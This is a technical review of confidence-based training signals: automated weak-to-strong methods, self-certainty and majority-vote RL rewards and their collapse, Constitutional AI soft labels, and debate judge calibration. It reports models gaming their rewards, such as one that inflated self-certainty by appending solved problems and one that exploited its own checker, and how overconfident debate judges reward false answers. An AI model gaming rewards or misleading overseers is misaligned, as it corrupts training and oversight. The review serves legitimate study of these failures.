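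If the teacher is right 70% of the time whichever reply is better, the last fraction is $0.3/0.7 = 0.43$. A student with a prior of 0.60 for A has prior odds of 1.5. Multiplying these by 0.43 gives posterior odds of 0.64, so the probability that A is better falls to 0.39. The training target now favours B, as the teacher does.

Suppose the student is still right only 60% of the time on such comparisons but gives A a probability of 0.98. The prior odds are 49, and the same label reduces them only to 21. The target for A is then 0.95, although the true probability is 0.39, so the student would be trained strongly toward an answer that is probably wrong. With a teacher of this accuracy, a label can reverse the student's preference only if the prior is below 0.70. If every prior is above that level, the targets always favor the answers the student already preferred.

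Overconfidence also distorts the estimate of the teacher's accuracy. The method has no true labels, so it estimates this accuracy from how often the teacher agrees with the student. If the student is right on 60% of comparisons and the teacher on 70%, and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 54\%$. With a prior of 0.60, the best-fitting accuracy for the teacher is the correct 0.70. With a prior of 0.98, the method counts most disagreements as teacher errors, and the best-fitting accuracy drops to 0.54. This calculation assumes one accuracy for all examples, which is simpler than the agents' error model. The label for B then barely changes the target, which stays at about 0.98.

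The later steps may not correct this. The method sharpens the targets where the posterior is confident and softens them where it is uncertain, so overconfident targets stay sharp. It then trains the student, refits the error model using the student's new predictions, and recomputes the labels. It runs this cycle twice. If the student has learned its own mistakes in the first round, its predictions will reinforce them in the second.

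EM posterior therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as good ranking. The probabilities were probably accurate in this experiment, because the student was a base model choosing between two short answers, and base models are usually well calibrated in that format. A post-trained student's priors might be much closer to 0.98 than to 0.60.

### Choosing examples by the teacher's confidence

Two other methods use the teacher's confidence to choose examples, but they select different ones. The curriculum method (PGR 0.68) ranks examples by the teacher's confidence and trains the student for two passes on the top half. It then trains the same student for three passes on the whole dataset at half the learning rate.

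The curriculum brings the harder examples back later, so it avoids the likely weakness of Burns and colleagues' confidence filter, which was training mostly on easy examples. It chooses which half to train on first using only the ranking of the teacher's scores. If the teacher became overconfident but ranked the examples the same way, the same half would come first, but the soft labels used as targets would be too extreme.

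Overlap density (PGR 0.75) instead prefers examples on which the teacher is moderately uncertain. Its reasoning is that a very confident label may reflect a superficial shortcut and a very uncertain one may be noise. It measures uncertainty by entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the teacher is certain and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when it gives both answers 50%. The preferred value is half the maximum, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.89. The penalty grows with the square of the distance from that value, so a label at 0.99 loses about 70% as much as a coin flip.

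Three other scores affect the choice. They measure whether a simple classifier can predict the weak label from the student's internal representation of the example, whether similar examples have the same weak label, and how many similar examples there are. The student trains on the best-scoring half of the examples, balanced between the two answers.

The fixed target makes overlap density more sensitive to miscalibration than the curriculum. If overconfidence doubled all the teacher's logit margins, a label with a confidence of 0.89 would rise to about 0.985, and one at 0.74 would rise to 0.89. Overlap density would then favour labels that used to have a confidence of 0.74, while the curriculum would choose the same examples as before. The other three scores would reduce this effect.

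The fifth method (PGR 0.62) adjusts the teacher's confidence based on what a student can learn. It trains a first student and records how much the loss on each example falls during training. If the loss barely falls, the method treats the label as noise and moves it toward 0.5. This makes the method less dependent on a calibrated teacher, but it can miss systematic mistakes, because a student can learn those very well too.

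These scores don't show which use of confidence is best, because each method has several other components and the agents tuned all of them against the same test set.

### Transfers to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

To test whether the methods worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two of them to mathematics and coding, where the model judges whether a solution is correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

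| PGR | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | worse than no gain |

The best method still scored 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second method hurt performance on coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. This is the clearest case in the experiment of a method failing because the model's own judgments were poor. Those judgments were less accurate on code, but the result doesn't show whether they were also miscalibrated.

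The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset that compares replies by helpfulness. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model's logit margins, which were too weak to correct many labels. For example, a margin of 0.1 corresponds to a prior of 0.525 that A is better. If a 70% accurate teacher then picks B, Bayes' rule lowers that probability to 0.32, compared with 0.30 for an even prior. The corrected labels are almost the same as the teacher's, so the method becomes ordinary training on weak labels. Comparing the teacher's labels with near-even priors also reveals little about the teacher's errors.

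The method thus failed because the signal was too weak, which isn't evidence that post-training had damaged calibration. An overconfident model would have caused the opposite problem, with its predictions overriding too many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't elicit the model's knowledge well. They asked only for a single-token choice between A and B, and didn't try letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations. Those changes might produce larger margins, but that would help only if the margins also favoured the right reply more often.

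### What selection by results may favour

If the student's confidence is informative on the dataset used, a search that keeps the method with the highest PGR may favour methods that rely on confidence. This is an inference from how the search works, and neither account of the experiment reports a test of it. Suppose one method reaches a PGR of 0.8 when confidence is informative and −0.1 when it isn't, while another ignores confidence and always reaches 0.5. Agents working on a dataset where confidence is informative will keep the first method. They can't tell from its score that it depends on confidence being informative, which may not be true on other datasets.

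The conditions here were favourable. The student was a base model, and the teacher was a chat model that had been fine-tuned for the task. Xie and colleagues found that such fine-tuning can greatly improve calibration. The second method's failure on coding fits the inference, as does Wen and colleagues' observation that the agents are particularly good at finding tricks specific to the data and models they work with. The best method's success on both new tasks counts against a strong version of the inference, because the agents had selected that method in the same way.

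A later experiment shows that such selection can produce methods that help little beyond the benchmark used to choose them, though it doesn't isolate the role of confidence. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 agents that looked for ways to reduce ten problems, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). In one test, three teams worked on jailbreaks, each targeting a single benchmark. All three improved on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average to scores on benchmarks they hadn't seen. When agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, the top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark kept out of the search. Chen and colleagues also note that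 the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upward. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of two points, the best would appear about five points better than it was.

In that study, confidence often appears as something to fix. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 12% added a calibration technique and 11% trained the model toward calibrated confidence, though some may have done both. One of the ten problems was concealing uncertainty, which the researchers measured partly by the expected calibration error (ECE) of verbalized confidence. About 11% of the methods addressed that problem, so it may account for much of the calibration work. More than half of the methods (56%) kept a generated training example only if it passed a rule-based check or agreed with other samples from the model. Only the agreement test relies on the model's consistency, and the published figure doesn't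 separate the two.

Wen and colleagues recommend that agents search across several domains and datasets, and that people then test the resulting methods on entirely new ones. To detect whether a method depends on reliable confidence, those tests would also have to include models whose confidence is unreliable. If every test uses a well-calibrated base model, a method that fails on overconfident students can still pass. A developer could, for example, rerun EM posterior with the post-trained version of the same student and compare the two PGRs.

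## Reinforcement learning with confidence as the reward

One of the automated researchers' most successful methods included a step that scored the student for being certain and for keeping its preference when the order of two replies was swapped. Other researchers have used such signals as the entire reward in reinforcement learning. RLVR needs an answer key. Where none exists, a developer can reward the model for being confident in a response, or for giving the same answer as in its other responses to the question. Reinforcement learning with true answers often raises confidence as a side effect, but here confidence is the target, so it has to keep tracking correctness while training directly optimizes it.

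### Rewards that need no answer key

Let $p_t$ be the model's probability distribution over its vocabulary $V$ at token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens. Self-certainty measures how far these distributions are from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability:

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{T|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr).$$

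Negative token entropy is a closely related reward:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Self-certainty and the entropy reward both increase as the model becomes surer of each next token, but only the entropy reward has a maximum, which is 0. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, with one token at probability 0.97 and the others at 0.01 each. Self-certainty is 2.1 and the entropy reward is −0.17. If the top token rises to 0.997 and the others fall to 0.001 each, self-certainty rises to 3.8 and the entropy reward rises to −0.02.

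Majority vote ignores token probabilities. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), a method from 2025, samples $N$ responses to a question and treats the most common final answer as if it were correct:

$$r_{\text{vote}}(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{ans}(y) \text{ is the most common of the } N \text{ answers,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A softer version rewards each response by the share of samples that gave the same answer. For the most common answer, this share is the semantic confidence. None of these formulas uses the true answer.

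### Intuitor's gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, which runs standard GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, sampling seven responses to each. They compared the results with those of GRPO using rewards based on either true answers or majority votes.

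| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| GRPO, true answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| GRPO, majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor scored within a few points of training with true answers on mathematics and did better on code, which was not in its training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it encourages the model to write out more of its reasoning before committing to an answer. But much of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's improvement on GSM8K, from 0.2% to 71.1%, must have come simply from learning to answer in the chat format, because before training it had mostly produced repetitive nonsense in that format.

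Self-certainty still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones after Intuitor training. On MATH-500, it separated them more clearly than after GRPO training with the true answers, according to a Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same pairwise comparisons as AUROC.

Two variants of Intuitor failed. In the first, a frozen copy of the base model computed the self-certainty scores. Around step 100, the model in training learned to inflate them by appending an extra, already solved problem to its answer. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Zhao and colleagues concluded that scoring with the current model prevents this kind of exploitation. It did in their runs, but not always in later experiments with longer training or other models. In the second variant, they optimized self-certainty directly as a loss, and accuracy also collapsed. Direct optimization can raise the score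 by sharpening the probabilities within any response, whereas Intuitor increases the probability of whole responses that score above their group's average.

### What these rewards do to the model's answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all such rewards sharpen the distribution a model starts with. Their main proof concerns majority vote. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a Kullback–Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model. If the majority answer has probability $p$ in the reference model, its best new probability is

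$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The update therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether that answer is right or wrong. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.60$, the odds go from 1.5 to 4.1, a probability of 0.80. If the updated model becomes the reference for another round, the odds rise to 11.1 and the probability to 0.92. A third round gives a probability of 0.97.

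With a fixed reference, the probability would stay at 0.80. But developers usually choose a much weaker penalty. At Intuitor's penalty strength of 0.005, a reward of 1 would multiply the odds by $e^{200}$, so even a fixed reference would hardly restrain the model. Real training moves only part of the way to the optimum at each update, so the figures above are upper limits.

A theorem by He and colleagues states that repeated rounds drive the probability of the initial majority answer to 1. It assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The second assumption is too weak for the proof as stated, because a probability can keep rising and still level off below 1. But the direction of the effect is clear, and a longer argument extends it to the other rewards.

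Sharpening can raise accuracy a lot without teaching the model anything. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gives its most common answer to each one 60% of the time. That answer is right on 70 questions, and on the other 30 the model gives the right answer 20% of the time. A random response is then right 48% of the time. After complete sharpening, the model always gives its most common answer and is right 70% of the time. Its semantic confidence has risen from 60% to 100%, but its most common answers are still right on only 70 questions. The model has therefore gone from 10 points underconfident to 30 points overconfident, and all 30 wrong answers are now high-confidence errors.

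He et al. observed this when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using the log-probability of the response as the reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already favoured. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Early gains and later collapse

On a large dataset, accuracy rises and then falls. He et al. trained the same base model on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on the AIME and AMC competitions. Early on, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of responses per question across five rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they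 combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The kind of failure depends on the reward. Using the product of a response's token probabilities as the reward favours short responses, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards that average certainty over tokens can be raised with repetitive text, which is easy to predict, and models trained with the two entropy rewards produced such text. Models trained with self-certainty or majority vote declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass.

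Models rewarded for confidence can collapse when training makes more passes over a smaller dataset. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH for up to 340 steps. With self-certainty as the only reward, responses shrank from about 990 tokens to short templates of about 100, and token entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 by step 60. Accuracy on GSM8K eventually reached zero. When the reward was agreement between answers, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% at step 120 to 0.0% at step 140. Responses in that run became longer and more varied but ended in the same dominant answer. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed under self-certainty, by about step 100.

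*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can become more confident as it becomes less accurate. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, mean self-certainty, which was the reward, rose from 55.03 to 61.54, so training appeared to be progressing by that measure while accuracy on the MATH validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero. The accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also fell to zero.

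In one example, the model had to list the divisors of 284. It computed 284/2 = 142, then checked its list again and again without including 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher at the end of training (101.60) than at the checkpoint with the best accuracy (93.74). The repeated checking had made the text more predictable without correcting the answer.

These drops in accuracy go beyond what the sharpening theorem predicts. In the example with 100 questions, accuracy reaches 70% and stays there, because where the majority answer is wrong, sharpening only makes the model more certain of it. Accuracy can reach zero only if the model also stops giving majority answers that were right.

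Lu and colleagues construct a case in which this happens on a single question. A model starts with three kinds of response: an uncertain wrong one with probability 0.80, a fairly certain right one with probability 0.19, and a very certain wrong one with probability 0.01. Training on self-certainty multiplies these probabilities by $1$, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$ respectively before rescaling, where $\theta$ grows as training continues. The right response's probability rises at first, peaks at 0.515, and then falls toward zero as the very certain wrong response overtakes it. The example is artificial, but it shows how the same reward and training method can produce early gains and then collapse.

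### Collapse and the number of problems

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, keeping the batch size and the number of steps (600) the same. Majority-vote training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Three random seeds gave the same contrast between 32 and 512. They attribute this to a model's ability to memorize answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had moved only about half as far from its starting distribution as the one trained on 512.

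*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. Problems share parameters, and some of those parameters push every answer the same way, for instance by making one number or format more likely everywhere. In Ding's simplified model, each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, + and −, and $z_i$ is the logit of + on problem $i$. It changes at the rate

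$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the probability of + on that problem, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the shared push, and $\langle F\rangle$ the average of $F$ over all problems. $F$ is the average push from a majority vote among three samples. A problem receives its own push only when it appears in a batch, hence the division by $N$. The shared parameter receives a push from every batch.

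If half the problems lean toward + and half toward −, their pushes on the shared parameter cancel. If chance then moves all the logits slightly toward +, the problems that favour + push harder and the others push less, as long as $p$ lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. The shift then grows and can eventually turn every answer into +. Once $p$ is outside that range, a small shift dies out. The outcome therefore depends on whether each problem settles on its own answer before the shared shift takes over. With more problems, each takes longer to settle, so the shift has more time to grow. Ding's simulations collapsed above about 536 problems when $\lambda$ was 0.1 and the model initially gave its preferred answers a probability of 0.62. When every problem started above 0.79, no simulation collapsed at any size tested.

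Training across problems can also prevent collapse. When the model becomes surer of its answer to one problem, it may become surer of its own answers to the others, and so settle on all of them sooner. If this effect is strong enough relative to the shared push, adding problems no longer causes collapse.

Ding tested the account on a small Transformer that compared the sums of two groups of three digits. The network never collapsed without the shared direction. Restoring the direction brought collapse back, and nearly every run failed when it was strong, which is good evidence that the direction caused collapse in that network. Collapse was much harder to predict from measurements of the initial network. The best predictor ranked runs by risk well (AUROC 0.87), but it was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. A bonus for keeping the two answers equally common stopped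 the network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance because a different shared pattern took over. Nobody has yet measured these effects in a language model, so the threshold that He and colleagues found between 128 and 512 problems may have other causes.

### Ways to avoid collapse

Given the dataset results, one possible use for these rewards is test-time training, in which a developer trains the model on the same questions it has to answer. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy on those problems rose and then held steady, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved.

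They also built a harder test from 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all of them, yet accuracy on AIME and AMC still improved. The gains therefore can't have come from correct labels. The model may have learned to use the answer format or to commit to an answer, and either could help on other problems.

Training on the 32 problems was "safe" only in the sense that overall accuracy did not collapse. Afterward, the model was almost unanimous on wrong answers, so a developer could no longer use agreement between samples to decide which test-time answers to check. It would be better to record the agreement before training.

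Another approach combines rewards that fail in different ways. Joarder and colleagues added self-certainty to the reward for agreement between answers, after standardizing each within the group of responses so that neither dominated because of its scale. This delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed between 65% and 73% up to step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260.

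They then added a penalty called KL-Cov. It finds the 2% of tokens whose log-probability and reward deviate most strongly from their averages in the same direction, and discourages large changes in the probability of those tokens. With it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still had 88.9% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 340, and the 3-billion-parameter model had 95.2%. Intuitor was at zero at both sizes. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers claim only resistance to collapse. The most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps before it failed, so 340 steps are too few to show whether the penalty prevents collapse.

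Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty but made the reward harder to earn. Their method sorts the tokens of each response by certainty and compares responses in ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least. A response beats another if it scores higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. This prevents a response from winning because of a few extremely certain passages. Responses under 550 tokens don't count, which rules out the short templates that Joarder and colleagues saw.

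In one comparison, accuracy under this method fell only from a peak of 73.4% to 72.7%, while Intuitor's fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. In another, rewarding just the two most certain responses in each group gave a higher peak than Intuitor's, 75.89% against 73.43%. But accuracy under that simpler reward had dropped to 65.54% by step 40, compared with 76.40% under the full method, and ended at 6.14%. The full method slows the loss of accuracy but still mostly rewards certainty. Its run on MATH lasted only 115 steps, and at the last checkpoint the responses that passed the filter were only two percentage points more accurate than the full batch.

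Self-verification may avoid the limit altogether. He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After proposing a solution, the model was prompted again to judge whether it was correct, and that judgment was the reward. Because checking a solution takes only arithmetic, while finding one takes a search, the model can reject a wrong solution even if it was sure of it when proposing it.

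Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checker and the reward became less accurate. The reward's accuracy then recovered to above 50%, and the share of truly correct solutions kept rising. Rewarding the log-probability of a response worked much less well. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base version succeeded with only one of them. He et al. class this as an external reward, alongside running code or checking a formal proof, but the model is still checking its own answers. The approach depends on tasks where checking is much easier than solving, and Kadavath et al. found that models had more trouble judging their own answers than judging answers from smaller models.

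### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. also measure how long each model takes to collapse. They reason that a model whose initial confidence tracks correctness should take longer to collapse when confidence is its reward. They train each model with majority vote as the reward and define the Model Collapse Step as the first step at which this reward matches the reward based on true answers less than 1% of the time.

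Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, models that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning on true answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than the usual measure, which compares a model's accuracy on one attempt with its chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models took 662 steps in total and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training would have. Their collapse steps fell into two clusters, 14 to 22 and 112 to 195, so the correlation may mostly reflect the difference between the clusters.

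He and colleagues list the measure as needing no answer key, but only the training can do without one, because the measure is defined by comparing the reward with true answers. It is also only indirect evidence that confidence tracks correctness, since they tested it against training gains and not against calibration or AUROC. In Ding's simplified model, whether training collapses depends on how certain the model is at the start and how strongly its problems are linked, not on the true answers. A late collapse could therefore mean that a model began confident, not that its confidence was justified. A developer who has an answer key can test directly whether confidence tracks correctness by sampling the untrained model and computing the AUROC of its majority shares.

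## Judge probabilities as training labels in AI feedback and debate

In AI feedback and debate, a judge separate from the model being trained compares two responses or answers and produces a probability. Developers use that probability as a training label or as the reward. The judge's choice determines the direction in which training moves the model, and the probability determines how strongly and how far.

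### Soft labels in Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels for harm. People supplied 16 written principles and a few worked examples, and a model did the labelling:

1. The assistant writes two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content.
2. A feedback model, normally a base model, reads the conversation, one of the principles chosen at random, and the two responses as options (A) and (B).
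3. The researchers read off its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" and rescale them to sum to 1. Raw probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 become a soft label of 0.60 for A.
4. A preference model learns to score responses from 182,831 of these labels, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The assistant then trains by reinforcement learning on the scores.

Bai and colleagues expected the labels to be fairly well calibrated because they came from multiple-choice answers, the format in which Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration. A check on their own test questions supported this. They report that soft labels led to much better results than hard labels, which round each probability to 0 or 1, but they give no figures.

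### From label to reward margin

The preference model gives each response a score. A's score minus B's, $m$, serves as a logit margin, so the model's probability that A is better is $\sigma(m)$. For a label $q$, the cross-entropy loss has the slope

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m) - q,$$

so it is lowest when $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$.

| Label for A | Margin with the lowest loss | Size of the first push, from $m = 0$ |
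|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.50 |

Labels of 0.60 and 0.99 both favour A, but the 0.99 label produces a gradient almost five times as large at the start of training, and the margin it trains toward is eleven times as large.

This also suggests why rounding does harm. Suppose the preference model can't tell 100 comparisons apart, and the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.60 on each. Soft labels produce a margin of 0.41. Rounded labels all favour A, so the margin keeps growing. Hard labels from people would do less damage if 60 of the 100 favoured A, because the preference model would average them and reach the same margin of 0.41.

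Inflated margins don't necessarily change which response the preference model ranks first, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the margins. For example, suppose an assistant can add a stern warning to its replies. The feedback model prefers the warning with probability 0.70 on one kind of prompt, and prefers no warning with probability 0.80 on another, equally common kind. The warning then changes the reward by +0.85 and −1.39 respectively, or −0.27 on average, so training discourages it. If the feedback model becomes overconfident on the first kind alone and gives 0.99 instead of 0.70, it still prefers the same reply in every comparison, but the average change becomes +1.60 and training encourages the warning on both kinds of prompt.

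### Clamping the labels after reasoning

In another version of the method, the feedback model reasoned step by step before it chose. On 438 test comparisons, this made the larger models noticeably better at picking the right response. But the model usually names its preferred option in its reasoning, so it then gives that option a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to a fixed range, replacing any value outside it with the nearest endpoint. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so they used 40–60%. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

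If nearly every probability starts near 0 or 1, clamping turns nearly every label into 0.40 or 0.60. The labels then show little more than which response the feedback model chose, with a target margin of 0.41 in favor of that response. Clamping doesn't restore calibration, because a feedback model that is right 90% of the time would need labels of 0.90 and margins of 2.2. On an earlier, easier set of comparisons, the models were right more than 90% of the time. Clamping probably helped by limiting how strongly the labels influenced the preference model. It may also have shifted the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, since the same preference model learned helpfulness from human choices, which weren't clamped.

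The version with reasoning also used an RLHF model instead of the base model, because the RLHF model writes better reasoning. Post-training could therefore explain some of the extreme probabilities, though Bai and colleagues attribute them to the reasoning. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the results can restore a graded label. If four chains out of five end in A, the label is about 0.8. Averaging five chains made the test choices slightly more accurate, but each label takes five times as much compute.

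### Debate and the agent score difference

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If the judge gives probabilities, each debater's reward can be the natural logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to its answer. For example, if the judge assigns 0.80 to answer A, the debater for A receives −0.22 and its opponent receives −1.61.

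Researchers usually evaluate debate by the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a judge who believed everything it was told would do well on this measure, because current models mostly tell the truth. Such a judge would provide no oversight. They propose measuring how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth, which they call the agent score difference:

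$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

Here $p_T$ is the judge's probability for the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_F$ is its probability for the false answer after a model has argued for it. These come from separate runs, so they needn't sum to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is 0. When two identical debaters argue simultaneously, the judge reads the same debate in both cases, so $p_F = 1 - p_T$ and the ASD is the judge's logit margin for the true answer.

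In a small experiment on 100 GSM8K problems, they tested several arrangements with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge and stronger models as debaters, some of which had a calculator. They used a Brier-score version of the ASD, which avoids infinite values and equals $4p_T - 2$ for these debates. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone, so the average probability on the right answer rose from about 0.81 to 0.85. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser assigned to one answer, scored only 0.28 to 0.37.

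The ASD can rise without any gain in accuracy, simply because the judge gives more extreme probabilities. If a judge is right on 80% of debates and always gives its chosen answer 0.80, the average ASD is 0.83. If it always gives 0.99, the average is 2.76, even though it makes just as many mistakes. The Brier version rises too, from 0.72 to 1.18. A higher ASD can therefore come from a more accurate judge or a more overconfident one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also scored the judge's probabilities with the ordinary Brier score, which penalizes unjustified confidence, and debate did better on that measure as well.

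### What a saturated judge teaches

A judge is saturated when its probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. The ASD may then be very large, but it only compares the two sides of a debate. To learn to argue better, a debater also needs different rewards for better and worse arguments on the same side. The table shows how much a debater's reward rises when its argument improves, under the logarithmic reward and under a Brier reward, $-2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's probability for the debater's answer.

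| Change in $p$ | Gain, logarithmic reward | Gain, Brier reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.990 → 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.001 → 0.010 | 2.30 | 0.036 |

The second and fourth rows describe a saturated judge. The debater it favours gains almost nothing from a better argument under either reward. The other debater gets a strong signal from the logarithmic reward but only a weak one from the Brier reward. If the judge reports exactly 0 or 1, neither debater's reward changes until an argument reverses the verdict. GRPO usually divides rewards by their spread within a group, which would enlarge the tiny differences but also the random variation in the judge's probabilities.

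Saturation does the most harm when the judge is wrong. If the judge assigns the false answer a probability of 0.99, the ASD is −4.6, and a model free to choose its side would score far higher by defending that answer.

### How well human judges are calibrated

The best early evidence about judges' probabilities comes from a study of human judges, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In it, 19 people, mostly members of New York University's debating team, debated and judged. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read, so they relied on the debaters' arguments and short quotations. After each round, the judge gave each answer a probability and decided whether to continue. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. The logarithmic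 scoring encourages judges to report what they believe.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | ECE of final judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between GPT-4 models | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were most accurate and best calibrated in debates between people. GPT-4's debates showed no clear advantage over consultancy, perhaps because the model quoted little useful evidence and argued poorly for wrong answers. In all four settings, judges were overconfident when they gave a probability above 90%. In the debates between people, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. When a judge gives the wrong answer a 95% probability, the honest debater scores −4.3 and the dishonest one scores −0.07, which is nearly the maximum.

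Overconfidence lowered the judges' scores. Those who consulted a single person were right 74% of the time but averaged −1.24. The penalty for continuing accounts for at most about 0.2 of that, so without it they would still have scored slightly below −1, the score for always saying 50%. A judge with the same accuracy who always said 74% would have scored −0.83.

A third of the mistakes in debates between people came from stopping too early, either after one round or just after the judge had switched sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in these cases. They also propose training an AI judge on either the right answers or human judges' probabilities. An AI judge trained on those probabilities would probably copy the human judges' overconfidence.

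*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. The judges gave a verdict and their confidence in it before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which either debated another copy of itself or acted as a single adviser with a randomly assigned position. There were 448 sessions of each kind. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score of a judge whose confidence always equalled the group's accuracy.

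| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% → 70.1% | 0.272 → 0.231 | 0.233 → 0.210 |
| Single adviser | 61.4% → 60.0% | 0.266 → 0.335 | 0.237 → 0.240 |

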